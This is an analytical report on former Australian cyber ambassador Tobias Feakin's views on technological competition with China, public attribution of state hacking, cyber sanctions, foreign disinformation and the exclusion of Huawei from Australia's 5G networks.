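# Tobias Feakin on technology, democracy and strategic competition with China

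## Why does Feakin see technology as a contest between states?

Tobias Feakin was Australia's first ambassador for cyber affairs and is now a consultant on geopolitics and technology. He wrote his doctorate on non-lethal technologies such as acoustic and electromagnetic devices, and from 2007 to 2012 he directed national security research at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. He then moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in Canberra, where he established the International Cyber Policy Centre, according to Policy Forum (2021). He helped to design the national cyber security strategy that created the ambassador's post, which he took up in January 2017. Aspen Digital's *Tobias Feakin* and other biographies say his term ended in 2023, but Feakin gave the end of 2022 in his farewell statement, published in iTnews' *Australia's first cyber ambassador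 moves on* (2023). In June 2023 he launched Protostar Strategy, which helps senior leaders "navigate the geopolitical and technological landscape", according to *Dr Tobias Feakin*, a profile by ASFA, Australia's pension fund association.

Feakin's clients therefore pay for advice on the same risks he describes in public. He is open about this. In McCrary Institute's *Cybersecurity Diplomacy and Technological Leadership with Australia's Toby Feakin*, a 2024 episode of the Cyber Focus podcast, he spoke of company boards weighing up risky suppliers and said this was where "I would like to be implanted to help them understand that". In the Harvard Business Review article *Navigating the New Geopolitics of Tech*, Feakin (2024) advised companies on preparing for geopolitical upheaval. His business interest is a reason to treat his later, more urgent statements with some care, but it cannot explain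 the view itself, which he held in office years before the firm existed. He also had an interest as ambassador, since by his own count the money he had for building up other countries' cyber defences grew from a million dollars to well over 100 million.

### Critical technology

Feakin's job was narrower at first. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs* (2016), which announced his appointment, described an envoy who would lead the country's international cyber effort and work with others against cybercrime. By early 2021 the title had become ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) had explained its reasoning a year earlier, when it invited public submissions for a new strategy and cited the "increasing interdependencies and linkages" between its cyber and technology interests (Jenkins, 2020, *Submissions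 open for DFAT's next strategy on international cyber and technology policy*). Artificial intelligence and other new technologies run on data that digital networks store and carry, so a diplomat who negotiates over the security of those networks soon has to deal with who builds them and what runs on them. The wider role continued after Feakin left. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* (2025), which named Jessica Hunter to the post, listed AI among the government's foreign policy priorities.

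In DFAT's *International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Strategy* (2021), the government defined critical technology as any technology, in use or emerging, that could greatly strengthen or endanger the country's prosperity, society or security. The examples are cyberspace, AI, 5G mobile networks, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection), quantum computing and synthetic biology, and the list is open-ended.

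This definition makes a technology critical because of its consequences for one country, not because of any technical property. A technology could become critical without changing if Australia came to depend on it more. The definition therefore takes a national perspective before Feakin's argument starts, since it sorts technologies by how they help or harm a particular state. That is reasonable for a foreign ministry, but it is different from asking what a technology does for the people who use it, and the difference matters for the dispute over tech nationalism below.

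### The argument

Feakin makes this case most concisely in the one-page introduction he signed for the 2021 Strategy, published by DFAT. Competition over technology, he wrote, is "increasingly at the centre of international politics and foreign policy". He acknowledged that states have always used technology for competitive gain. He argued that countries able to harness the current wave of innovation, limit its risks and use its power to transform will gain economic, political and security advantages, and that those that do this best "will be at the forefront of 21st century leadership".

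The introduction does not explain why the present wave of technology should matter more than earlier ones if states have always competed over technology. Feakin had offered an explanation in Berlin in November 2019, at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. According to the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Tech Nationalism* (2019), he told a panel that technology was now "front and center of geopolitics". He had looked for a historical parallel but could not think of another time when so many important technologies were maturing at such a similar rate, with such deep effects on economies, national security and society.

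In the 2024 interview, Feakin named AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and faster connectivity as the technologies that matter most, and described what he called a virtuous circle, in which progress in each speeds up the others. Because these technologies are arriving at once and accelerating one another, a country that falls behind in one will tend to fall behind in the rest, and a country that gets ahead can turn its lead into wealth, influence and military strength. This conclusion is an inference, since Feakin never quite states it, but without something like it there is no reason to think that being early matters so much.

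The claim that these technologies reinforce one another is plausible, and the claim that they bring advantages to states that use them well is close to a truism. The argument is weaker on how much a state must do to gain those advantages. In 2021 Feakin wrote of countries that "harness" innovation, which a country can do with technology invented elsewhere. The body of the Strategy, a government position, likewise says the economic and military benefits go "particularly" to early adopters. By 2024 he was asking for more, telling the McCrary Institute that a state must lead the development of these technologies all the way to the finished product. Few countries can do that, and Australia is hardly one of them. Feakin had conceded in Berlin that Australia was no superpower and would not be the main place where many of these technologies were developed, and he saw its role as helping to shape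 the environment into which they came. The 2021 version of the argument therefore suits a middle-sized country better than the 2024 version does.

Bill Drake of the University of Zurich, one of the Berlin panel's two moderators, reminded the audience that governments have treated technology as a national contest many times before. His examples included the American alarm over Sputnik, the "missile gap" and the French effort to build national champions against IBM. The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in rockets, turned out not to exist. These precedents suggest that a government's feeling that it is in a decisive technological contest is weak evidence that it is in one, though they don't refute Feakin's point, which was about how many technologies are maturing together.

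### Two phases of China policy

The rival is mostly China, which is also Australia's largest trading partner. In the Cyber Focus interview, Feakin divided Australian policy into two phases. He called the first, from about 2016 to 2022, "security first". Officials had concluded that the balance had tipped too far towards economic ties and that much of the country's security architecture was, in Feakin's word, "undercooked". A large Chinese contract in Darwin, on the sensitive northern coast, had been an early warning. The government then began to publicly name China as the source of cyber operations, added national security to its screening of foreign investment in 2017, and kept high-risk vendors out of its 5G networks, a decision Feakin called the "hammer blow".

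The second phase, since 2022, is "guarded engagement". The Australian government has again given more weight to the economic relationship and changed its international rhetoric about China, while reviews of supply chains have continued and expanded to newer products such as internet-connected electric cars. Feakin calls this rebalancing "very justified". The shift coincided with a change of government in May 2022.

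Feakin's account should be read as a participant's, since he was in office for nearly all of the first phase and almost none of the second, and he speaks well of both. The two phases still help explain what he means by competition. In his telling, a government facing China must balance economic gain against security risk and try to land "somewhere in the sweet spot in the middle", and it may reasonably choose a different balance a few years later. Countries keep trading without any of them winning outright, which is a fair description of strategic competition in the sense of long-term rivalry short of war.

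### Race, healthy competition or tech nationalism?

The idea of a sweet spot in the middle sits awkwardly with what Feakin said later in the same conversation, because a middle position is of little use in a race. He argued that states that lead the development of the converging technologies will be at the front of this century's power structures, "and so it is a race and we need to get there first".

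Ministers had used calmer language when he was ambassador. In the speech *Launch of the International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Strategy*, Marise Payne, then Australia's foreign minister, called competition in these fields "laudable and indeed vital to a thriving global economy". Payne said the challenge was to keep the competition healthy and avoid a "race to the bottom" in what is ethical and allowed.

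The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because Payne's race to the bottom is about standards and Feakin's race is about speed. Payne also repeated the core of Feakin's argument almost word for word, saying that nations which harness waves of innovation gain economic, political and security advantages. The real tension is that Payne, in the same speech, listed "the aggressive pursuit of technological dominance" among the things that worried Australia, and it is hard to see how a rival would distinguish that from a determination to get there first. A government that believes it must arrive first will also be tempted to drop standards that slow it down. Feakin's safeguard is for governments to set clear outer limits, including the values they expect technology to respect, and to leave developers room to work within them. He did not explain in the interview what should happen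 if a rival sets wider limits and pulls ahead.

The sharpest challenge to this way of thinking came on the Berlin panel. Its other moderator was Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology who, like Drake, had spent about 20 years working on the liberalisation of telecommunications. The captions don't distinguish between the two moderators, but the discussion suggests that it was Mueller who defined tech nationalism as treating technology as an instrument of national competition. Liberalisers had tried to build a market in which companies competed to serve customers anywhere in the world. Now states were turning that competition into one over their own power, and consumers and civil society counted for less.

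Later in the session, Mueller argued that China had long kept American internet companies out of its market on the same reasoning that Western governments now used against Chinese suppliers. If every government distrusts foreign companies because it distrusts their home states, he said, countries will end up with separate national systems supplied by national vendors. He also argued that technology development was falling under "a military agenda", in which the United States hoped to keep its global dominance by holding down any country that might match its economic weight.

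Feakin had rejected the label early on. "I would not say Australia is a tech nationalist", he told the panel; the government was taking "a more strategic view" of what it wanted from technology. When Mueller turned to 5G, Feakin replied that the decision rested on principles that applied to any vendor from any country. He added that telecommunications companies had asked for certainty before they invested, and that an economy running on a network it could not trust had no certainty either. He said Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker at the centre of the argument, still had a thriving business in other parts of the Australian market, and that the government supported this. According to the Internet Governance Forum transcript, he also argued that nobody can separate the technical and political sides of such decisions, because a government has to decide how much risk it will accept.

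This is a decent answer to the charge of protectionism, since Australia had no 5G equipment maker of its own to enrich. Drake, who was less sure than Mueller, made a similar observation about the United States, where the restrictions on Huawei were costing American companies billions and many firms were asking for exemptions. But Feakin did not address the point about reciprocity. Every country, including China, can invoke a principle that is neutral on paper, and if they all do, the bordered markets that Mueller feared will follow, however sincere each government is. Mueller, however, had little to offer a government that has good reason to distrust a supplier and still has to choose one.

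Feakin's position has since moved in the direction Mueller described, though Mueller does not favour it. In 2019 Feakin defended the free flow of data. He thought that, except for highly classified material, the claim that information is safer when stored domestically was often misleading, and he called it a "kind of nationalist position". In 2024 he recalled spending "a disproportionate amount" of his time at the United Nations fighting the language of data sovereignty, but said Western governments now use the term routinely, "and fair enough". He said they had expected market forces to deal with security risk, and that this had not happened to the degree they hoped. He praised American semiconductor policy as one of the most successful supply chain policies since at least the Cold War, and mentioned Australia's billion-dollar investment in a quantum computing facility in Brisbane.

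Feakin's view is tech nationalism if the term means treating technology as an instrument of national power, and the signed introduction of 2021 already fits that definition. It is less clear that his view qualifies if the term also requires favouring firms by nationality. He credits TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, among others, with the new chip investment, and he is pleased that plants are being built in Malaysia and India. He seems loyal to a group of friendly countries more than to one country, so "bloc" would be a better word than "nation". Mueller's complaint about open markets applies to blocs as well.

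Feakin also looks beyond the race between the United States and China. In *A.I. Geopolitics Beyond the U.S.-China Rivalry*, an essay published by Aspen Digital in early 2025, he argued that the story of a two-way race overlooks Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Governments there choose whose AI to adopt, hold most of the votes in multilateral bodies and are writing their own rules. He urged Washington to fund open-source AI that these countries could adapt, while acknowledging that adversaries could exploit it too. That proposal would make little sense if the only aim were to beat China. But he still sees a contest, and warns that China will set the rules of global AI governance if the United States stays away. The essay therefore treats poorer countries both as independent actors and as places where the two larger powers compete.

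### How close is the finish line?

Feakin's change in tone may come partly from expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) much sooner. The term usually means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though Feakin did not define it. He told the McCrary Institute in 2024 that, on a stage in Melbourne in about 2019, he had said AGI was 50 or more years away. While preparing for a more recent talk, he had revised that to about five years. The earlier figure comes from his memory, and he did not explain how he reached either estimate. He cited the change as a sign of how quickly technologies speed up when they interact.

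That 2024 estimate put AGI five years away, in 2029, and it has held up so far. The Free Press Journal (October 2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg (November 2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Both are forecasting the progress of their own industry, and "minimal" AGI is presumably easier to reach. Even so, Feakin's 2024 estimate now looks ordinary, perhaps slightly cautious. His 2019 estimate looks badly wrong, and a forecast that fell by 45 years in about five is a weak basis for national strategy, whether the strategy assumes AGI is near or far off.

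Feakin estimated in 2024 that the United States and its partners had opened a gap of about five years in advanced chips. He warned them against complacency, saying that restrictions would push China to innovate faster. He also recalled the "quite lazy analysis" of the early 2010s, which held that China could steal data but would not know what to do with it. In AI models, the gap in late 2026 is much smaller. The strongest public models are American, while the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind. The Lowy Institute's *US-China*, an article from November 2026, describes export controls as one of the key tools the United States has used to protect its lead. The two gaps are compatible, but they suggest that the chip advantage gives the United States a shorter lead in AI than Feakin's five years might suggest.

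When Feakin, an Australian speaking to an American host, said "we need to get there first", he clearly meant both countries and their friends. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026, two days after the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals to that model and to another, Claude Mythos 5. The plain meaning of "foreign nationals" includes Australians, whom Feakin had counted in his "we".

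## How does Feakin say foreign states use technology against democracies?

Before a security summit in Canberra in August 2021, Public Sector Network's *Speaker Spotlight* (2021) asked Feakin to name the most pressing threat to national security in his field. He listed hacking by states and others, cybercrime, attempts to reset international law and norms to suit authoritarian governments, and technology used to control societies. He said the threat that technological innovation poses to liberal democratic values was "of most concern".

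He did not mention disinformation by name, though the 2021 Strategy has a chapter on it. Unlike hacking, disinformation only has to reach an audience and doesn't require breaking into a computer system.

Feakin described the dispute over norms at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, in March 2019. According to the official transcript, the Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' *The Lowy Institute International Cyber Engagement Q and A* (2019), he said some countries interpret human rights online differently and so want societies to work differently. They argue for this at the United Nations and at ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names. Feakin held that the important legal rules already exist. UN experts had agreed in 2013 that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, and that "would include elections". The problem was the "grey space" below armed conflict, where states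 disagree about what those rules forbid. In early 2018 he had told InnovationAus that some states push boundaries, including through election interference, "and others copy that".

### What the 2021 Strategy promised

The interview gave no examples of technology that controls societies, but the government's 2021 Strategy cites internet shutdowns by governments and facial recognition used to monitor people's daily lives. Most of the victims live under the governments responsible, so this threatens democracies mainly if the technology or the rules behind it spread.

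In its chapter on democratic principles, DFAT committed Australia to support uses of technology that protect democracy and to oppose uses that weaken it. The chapter warns that hostile actors may target voter information, political parties, voting technology or the reporting of results. It treats public trust as the underlying target, and on that view an attacker can succeed without changing any votes if enough people stop believing the count.

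The chapter on disinformation accepts that all governments try to influence debate abroad, and calls this legitimate when they do it openly. It warns about deception, which is aided by automated accounts, messages aimed at susceptible groups and "deep fakes" (fabricated audio or video made with machine learning). It includes only one numbered action, to build partnerships that raise awareness and resilience, supported by training for officials and civil society in South-East Asia and the south-west Pacific. The government would work with social media companies and consider regulation if they did not cooperate. The chapter also acknowledges that some states may label legitimate criticism as disinformation.

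The chapter claims that malicious actors have "effectively hijacked public discourse" around elections. It cites as evidence organised manipulation campaigns in 70 countries, and 570 deceptive news sites with over 70 million monthly engagements on Facebook. These figures measure activity and reach, but don't show that anyone changed their mind.

Feakin's public remarks on disinformation seem to be few and brief. The most specific are about Taiwan, which he told the McCrary Institute in 2024 "gets everything thrown at it". He compared it to Ukraine, long a testing ground for Russian cyber operations, and said Taiwan had dealt with hacking, disinformation and interference for years. He called his visits there "eye opening", but did not describe a particular campaign or say whether any had worked. If he is right, other democracies can learn from Taiwan what they may face. However, Beijing claims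 Taiwan as its own territory and has reasons to try things there that it may not try in Australia.

### Naming the culprit: Cloud Hopper

Feakin says much more about hacking, and his main remedy is public attribution. He told the Lowy audience that technical evidence alone does not settle whether to name a state. Officials also consider how certain the intelligence agencies are, how much the operation harmed Australia, and the policy environment. Departments then meet to decide, with the foreign minister closely involved because the decision could affect relations with the other country. Attribution is therefore a political decision based on intelligence, so a government's choice not to name a state is poor evidence that the state is innocent.

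The second half of the remedy is sharing what the agencies know. Feakin recalled in the 2024 interview that he would receive highly classified papers, some from allies, containing information that industry needed. Officials had to remove whatever made the material so secret and leave something companies could use, such as the technical signatures of an intrusion. Companies could then search their own networks for them. Feakin said that naming the state responsible helped persuade businesses and the public that the threat was serious enough to act on.

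His leading example is Cloud Hopper, a hacking campaign against managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for other businesses. Breaking into one provider could give hackers access to many clients' networks. On 21 December 2018, Australian ministers blamed a group known as APT10, acting for China's Ministry of State Security (Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs, *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft*, 2018). Speaking for the US government, Pompeo and Nielsen dated the intrusions to at least 2014 and said the affected clients included global companies in at least 12 countries (*Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers*, 2018).

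The Australian complaint was limited to the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. China had promised to refrain from such theft, jointly with the rest of the G20 in 2015 and directly with Australia in 2017. The ministers referred businesses to advice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Alastair MacGibbon of the Centre said there were Australian victims, but the government did not disclose who they were, according to Caixin Global's *Australia Blasts China for Allegedly Hacking Australian Companies* (2018).

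Feakin says this was the first time Australia had spoken publicly about how the ministry operated in cyberspace, and he credits the government with "bravery". Writers at ASPI, his former institute, had been complaining about the delay. *The great wall of silence*, published on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist shortly before the announcement, noted that Australia had just blamed Russia for hacking a small British television station but had not named the culprits behind costly attacks on Australian targets. The 2021 Strategy lists nine attributions between December 2017 and April 2021, six to Russia and one each to North Korea, Iran and China.

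That list omits an attack on the networks of parliament and the main political parties, which the government disclosed in early 2019. The prime minister blamed a "sophisticated state actor", and the Strategist's *Espionage or interference* argued that China had the motive, the capability and the track record. Payne told the Lowy audience that the investigation was continuing and would not promise to name anyone, and two years later the Strategist named no one either. The government did not use Feakin's main remedy, although this was the Australian case closest to what he says worries him most, an attack on democratic institutions.

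### APT40 and Volt Typhoon

Australia named the Chinese ministry again in July 2021, saying it had exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to reach thousands of computers worldwide (Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs, *Australia joins international partners in attribution of malicious cyber activity to China*, 2021). In July 2024 Australia led an advisory on APT40, another group working for the ministry. The United States, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan and South Korea co-signed it, according to The Nightly's *Unmasked China-backed hacker group APT40 an 'ongoing threat' to Australian companies*. In one case from April 2022, the hackers stole hundreds of usernames and passwords from an Australian organisation.

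Feakin, by then out of government, was delighted. He remembered Japan and South Korea being nervous about naming culprits when he first tried to bring partners together. He also noticed that the advisory contained technical detail and that intelligence agencies had run the process, whereas foreign ministries ran it in his day. He expects the links between these agencies to keep information moving and give other countries the confidence to join in. The technical detail also matters for his argument because a network engineer can do more with a description of an intruder's methods than with a diplomatic statement.

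China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations, according to *Australia has accused China backing cyber espionage group*, from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). A commentator in another UTS article, *Australia among several countries calling out China for cyber attacks*, pointed out that the United States and others conduct cyber espionage against China. Rachel Noble, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, said, "Of course, we spy on other countries" (Euronews, 2022). The fact that other countries also spy doesn't undermine the Cloud Hopper complaint, because that complaint was about commercial theft that both governments had renounced. Complaints about ordinary spying on government networks are harder to defend on principle, though a government may still want to warn the victims.

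Volt Typhoon is the American name for a Chinese state-backed group that hid inside the networks of US infrastructure, including utilities and transport. US authorities issued a formal warning about it in May 2023. Brendan Dowling, who succeeded Feakin as ambassador, said on the Technology and Security podcast in 2024 that the intruders "live off the land", which means they behave on a network as if they belonged there and are much harder to detect. Dowling saw a risk that they were targeting Australia as well.

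Feakin reads such access, which has little value for spying, as preparation for "just in case scenarios" on the edge of war. He told the McCrary Institute that infrastructure companies must understand they are facing a state's "A team". While he was in office, governments discussed this "pre-positioning" only in secret, and he was surprised that Washington went public.

In May 2020, in DFAT's *Unacceptable malicious cyber activity*, Feakin reminded states of an agreed norm against intentionally damaging infrastructure that serves the public. Hidden access damages nothing until someone uses it, so the norm as he stated it doesn't clearly cover Volt Typhoon. He agreed in 2024 that the law here is something of a grey area. A hidden intruder in a power grid threatens an autocracy as much as a democracy, so his case on this point is about military rivalry and has little to do with democratic values.

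### Sanctions

At the Lowy Institute in 2019, Feakin said governments were discussing what consequences they could impose beyond naming those responsible. He described how the United States identifies individual officers in bodies such as China's Ministry of State Security or Russia's military intelligence service, then imposes consequences on the person, the organisation and the nation. This seems to be the closest he came in public to arguing for a cyber sanctions law, and there is no clear record of him promoting the eventual law by name.

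Parliament passed that law on 2 December 2021, modelling it partly on the US Magnitsky Act, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia*. The rules that followed let the foreign minister freeze the assets and ban the travel of anyone who caused, assisted or was complicit in a "significant" cyber incident, or an attempt at one (DFAT, *Snapshot Significant Cyber Incidents Sanctions Regime*). The minister may consider factors such as whether the conduct was malicious and whether it disabled an essential service, as the Australian Government (2025) explained when it used the power again in February 2025.

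The first person sanctioned under the law, in January 2024, was Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian whom the government held responsible for his part in stealing 9.7 million records from the health insurer Medibank. Anyone who gives Ermakov assets risks up to ten years in prison, according to Mondaq's *New thematic sanctions for malicious cyber activity*. Dowling said it took about 18 months to identify the person behind the theft, and that the United States and Britain imposed matching sanctions. He also said that only they and Australia really used sanctions against cybercriminals, and that bringing the criminals to justice was a better outcome. Unlike Ermakov, the people Feakin gave as examples in 2019 were foreign intelligence officers.

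### Does naming a state change its behaviour?

Feakin said in 2019 that countries had to act jointly "to actually really reshape behaviour in cyberspace". The record since then is discouraging. Australia and its partners named the same Chinese ministry in 2018, 2021 and 2024, and in the 2024 advisory they still called the threat "ongoing".

In November 2025 Mike Burgess, head of Australia's domestic spy agency, warned that foreign spies were increasingly targeting private companies. The University of Queensland's *High impact sabotage* (2025) reports one example, in which commercial data stolen from a major exporter gave a foreign country a significant advantage in contract negotiations. The report does not name the country responsible, but the Cloud Hopper statement had condemned this kind of theft seven years earlier.

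The operations have also become more ambitious. In Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026), Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon cite Volt Typhoon and the later Salt Typhoon, which penetrated major American telecommunications companies. They conclude that China has moved from mostly spying in cyberspace to being able to achieve strategic effects there. Australia's parliament also remains a target. Officials counted nearly 20,000 phishing attempts (messages that trick people into giving up access) in the nine months to March 2026, according to AAP's *MP's messaging account hacked by foreign state actor*.

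This gives little support to the idea that public attribution deters China. It doesn't prove that attribution had no effect, because nobody can observe how much hacking there would have been without it.

Feakin's 2024 argument that publicity helps potential victims defend themselves is better, but harder to test. It supports publishing technical details more than naming states, because an engineer can block an intrusion without knowing which ministry ordered it. Naming the state adds attention from company boards and the public, though Feakin acknowledges how little of that there can be. He has often expected an incident to transform cyber security and been left "a bit disappointed".

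### How much does foreign disinformation move voters?

Disinformation probably has less effect than the Strategy's language implies, at least in established democracies. UTS (2020) found little evidence that Chinese disinformation had improved China's image in Australia, which Payne had named as one of its aims. The share of Australians who trusted China to act responsibly had fallen from 52% to 23% in two years.

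Wark (2024), in *Foreign Interference Online*, reviewed Canada's experience. According to leaked intelligence, Chinese diplomats and local proxies were told in 2021 to portray the Conservative Party as too critical of China, but nobody knows how widely they did so or whether voters noticed. Independent reviews found that foreign interference had not affected the outcome of Canada's 2019 or 2021 elections. Wark's "working hypothesis" is that state disinformation rarely changes what a society thinks, though it adds noise and reinforces what people already believe. Those effects may be enough for an attacker who only wants citizens to doubt their elections.

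International IDEA's more recent *Resisting Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference*, which draws on material up to September 2025, compared Georgia, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. It found that foreign campaigns depended on domestic help in all four countries, and judged that any foreign effect on South Africa's 2024 election was rather limited. In Georgia, Russian-sponsored outlets have little appeal to Georgian speakers, who get similar messages from local parties and media, often without recognising the link to Russia. International IDEA still thinks foreign manipulation could be decisive where democratic institutions are already weak. These case studies can't separate the effect of a foreign message from that of the politicians who repeat it. They do suggest that a government worried about disinformation should pay as much attention to its own politics as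 to Beijing or Moscow, whereas Feakin's account focuses on competition between states.

Counting votes also misses the people foreign interference hurts most directly. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report of the Select Committee on Foreign Interference through Social Media* records that a Senate committee completed its inquiry into the problem in August 2023. The committee described death threats, hacking attempts and surveillance against members of the Iranian, Tibetan, Chinese and Ukrainian communities, according to The New Daily's *Social media giants on notice over foreign cyber threat* (2023). Some Ukrainians received messages describing how they would be executed. Such threats can frighten people out of public life without changing anyone's views, and they fit the government's definition of foreign interference better than a misleading post does.

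## What makes a technology supplier trustworthy?

A company that supplies a network already has access to it and doesn't need to break in as a hacker would. In August 2018 the Australian government decided to keep high-risk vendors out of its 5G mobile networks. A high-risk vendor is a supplier that a foreign government could compel to act against the customer's interests, and in effect the decision excluded the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Feakin defended it at length on the Berlin panel in November 2019 and noted that Australia had made a similar choice for its national broadband network in 2012.

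### The case for the 5G decision

In older mobile networks, engineers could separate the core, which handles switching and customer data, from the edge, which is mostly antennas. A government could let a supplier it distrusted build the edge but not the core. Feakin argued that a mature 5G network, five or ten years after launch, would have no identifiable core to protect. Hawes (2022), a legal scholar at UTS, quotes Mike Burgess, who led the Australian Signals Directorate at the time, as saying that "the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G networks". This is because 5G uses software for many jobs that used to need dedicated equipment at a few central sites, and operators can run that software close to the antennas.

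The supplier of a 5G network needs constant access to it. According to the Internet Governance Forum transcript, Feakin said this made 5G unlike traditional cyber security, in which defenders try to keep outsiders out. He compared choosing a supplier to handing over the keys to the car. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a researcher at a German foundation, distinguished two risks. Attackers can exploit a flaw in the software, which governments roughly know how to address by setting security requirements. But someone can also misuse the legitimate access that the supplier needs to maintain and repair the network. However many technical requirements a government sets, the operator still has to trust the supplier not to abuse that access.

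Feakin said officials had studied a range of ways to reduce the risk, whoever the vendor was, and "actually none of them worked". The cost would have been "off the chart" without providing any real assurance, so a low price was irrelevant. He was worried about failure as well as spying, because driverless cars that rely on the network need an uninterrupted signal.

Most of this is reasonable, but the argument depends heavily on the claim that every mitigation failed, and Feakin gave no details of what officials had tried. One of the moderators, apparently Milton Mueller, replied that in that case Australia shouldn't have 5G at all. Feakin answered that it had to have 5G and therefore needed a supplier it could trust. The engineering explains why trust matters so much, but a government needs other grounds for deciding which supplier to trust.

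Britain at first decided differently, choosing in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the edge of its 5G networks while keeping it out of the core. It reversed that decision in July, mainly because new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply had made the company's future equipment harder to vet. Because Britain adopted Australia's policy for a different reason, its reversal does not settle whether the Australians were right about the core.

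The argument about cost also depends on the buyer being able to afford another supplier. Jyoti Panday, who writes about Indian technology policy, told the panel that an Indian government task force had recognised Huawei as indispensable in some areas because India could not afford vendors that were more trusted but more expensive.

### "Vendor agnostic, country agnostic"

Feakin told the panel that Australia's 5G decision was "vendor agnostic, country agnostic" and declined to say whether Huawei was an arm of the Chinese state. Malcolm Turnbull, whose government made the decision, was blunter after he left office as prime minister. In an interview reported by Bermingham in *Australia’s Huawei 5G ban is a ‘hedge’ against future Chinese aggression*, he said Australia had refused companies obliged to help their own country's intelligence services. He said it had to hedge against the chance that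 friendly countries would not stay friendly.

Turnbull's question is neutral in that officials can put it to a company from any country. But the answer depends on the laws and conduct of the company's home country, so a government that asks the question properly will soon have to distinguish between countries.

By 2024 Feakin had dropped the formula. On the McCrary Institute podcast, he discussed the 5G decision as part of an account of Australia and China, between a Chinese contract in Darwin and Chinese electric cars. The host asked about companies whose home country could legally force them to hand over data, and added that they were both "talking about the same country". Feakin replied, "Absolutely, absolutely." His later version is more candid, and also easier to defend, because he admits that the judgement is partly about a particular government.

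### The replies in Berlin

Donald Morrissey, a Washington lobbyist for Huawei, argued that a company's home country proves little about whether it can be trusted. He said Huawei and its competitors have much the same supply chain, about a third of it in the United States, a third in China, and a third in Europe and Taiwan, and that a hostile government could interfere anywhere along it. He wanted independent testers to check every vendor's products and operations. He also said that operators test each patch before installing it, so updates aren't automatic the way they are on a phone.

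Feakin's claim that no mitigation worked presumably covers outside testing, though he didn't say why testing would fail. A panellist, probably Kleinhans, gave one reason at the end of the session, saying that inspecting source code gives a good idea of a vendor's general quality but the systems are too complex for inspection to rule out back doors. Feakin did not address supply chains. He could have said that a Chinese factory making parts for Ericsson does not maintain the finished network and so lacks the access that worried him. Such a factory could still tamper with the parts, so a weaker version of Morrissey's point would still hold.

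Mueller said the argument "works both ways" and would apply to Apple and Google abroad. Kleinhans accepted that any government could in theory coerce a company under its own laws, but he thought governments differed in how they respond to suspicion. After Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance in 2013, officials in Washington debated reform openly and Apple fought its government in court. China had done nothing comparable during the dispute over Huawei. Mueller objected that the American reforms protected Americans. Kleinhans thought this objection was not quite right.

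Feakin left that exchange to Kleinhans, and it remains the weakest part of his case. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order compelled a supplier to act against its customers' interests, which is what defines a high-risk vendor. Australia can reply, with good reason, that it trusts Washington more than Beijing. But then the test depends on alliances as well as law, and Turnbull's warning that friends may not stay friends applies to the United States too.

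Kleinhans also argued that removing Chinese equipment makes a country less dependent on China but does not make its network secure. Operators still have to do all the ordinary security work. Feakin accepted that nobody could promise complete security. The Salt Typhoon intrusions into American networks later bore out Kleinhans's argument, since they happened even though Washington had worked for years to keep Huawei out.

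### How strong is the evidence against Huawei?

Hawes finds the evidence against Huawei surprisingly thin. No public investigation had shown the company helping China to spy, and British testers who had examined its equipment for years reported in 2019 that they did not believe the defects they had found came from Chinese state interference. Hawes also examined a 2021 Bloomberg report that Chinese spies had used a Huawei software update to plant malicious code in an Australian telecommunications company in 2012. Telstra had never installed Huawei equipment in its networks, Optus and TPG rejected the claim, and the reporters could not say what the spies had taken. Hawes accepts that a ban may be prudent, but thinks it gives Australians a false sense of security.

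The Strategist's *Australia and the great Huawei debate* (2019) draws a different lesson from the British tests, which could judge only technical risks. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said Huawei's equipment was much more likely than other vendors' to contain a vulnerability. The article also faults Huawei for failing to explain its ownership clearly. It adds that Huawei had reportedly set up more than 300 Communist Party branches by 2007, although one of its executives spoke of a single branch. Hawes replies that the party organisation inside Huawei mostly serves management, as a kind of motivational training centre.

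Both readings of the British tests can be right, because sloppy software is not evidence of sabotage. Neither addresses the main Australian worry, that Beijing might give Huawei an order years later. A member of the Berlin audience said Huawei could comply simply by passing on what it knew about the layout of a customer's network, which would save an attacker months of work. Testing the equipment for back doors would not detect this.

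That makes Turnbull's hedge a good argument when a country will rely on the infrastructure for decades. It also means Huawei could not have passed the test by behaving well.

### Darwin and the screening of investment

Australia had already seen a government reconsider a contract after signing it. In 2015 the Chinese company Landbridge won a 99-year lease on the Port of Darwin, which Feakin remembers as an early warning. At the time, a state or territory could sometimes sell or lease an asset to a private foreign company without review by the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the government on foreign purchases. The government closed that gap in 2016.

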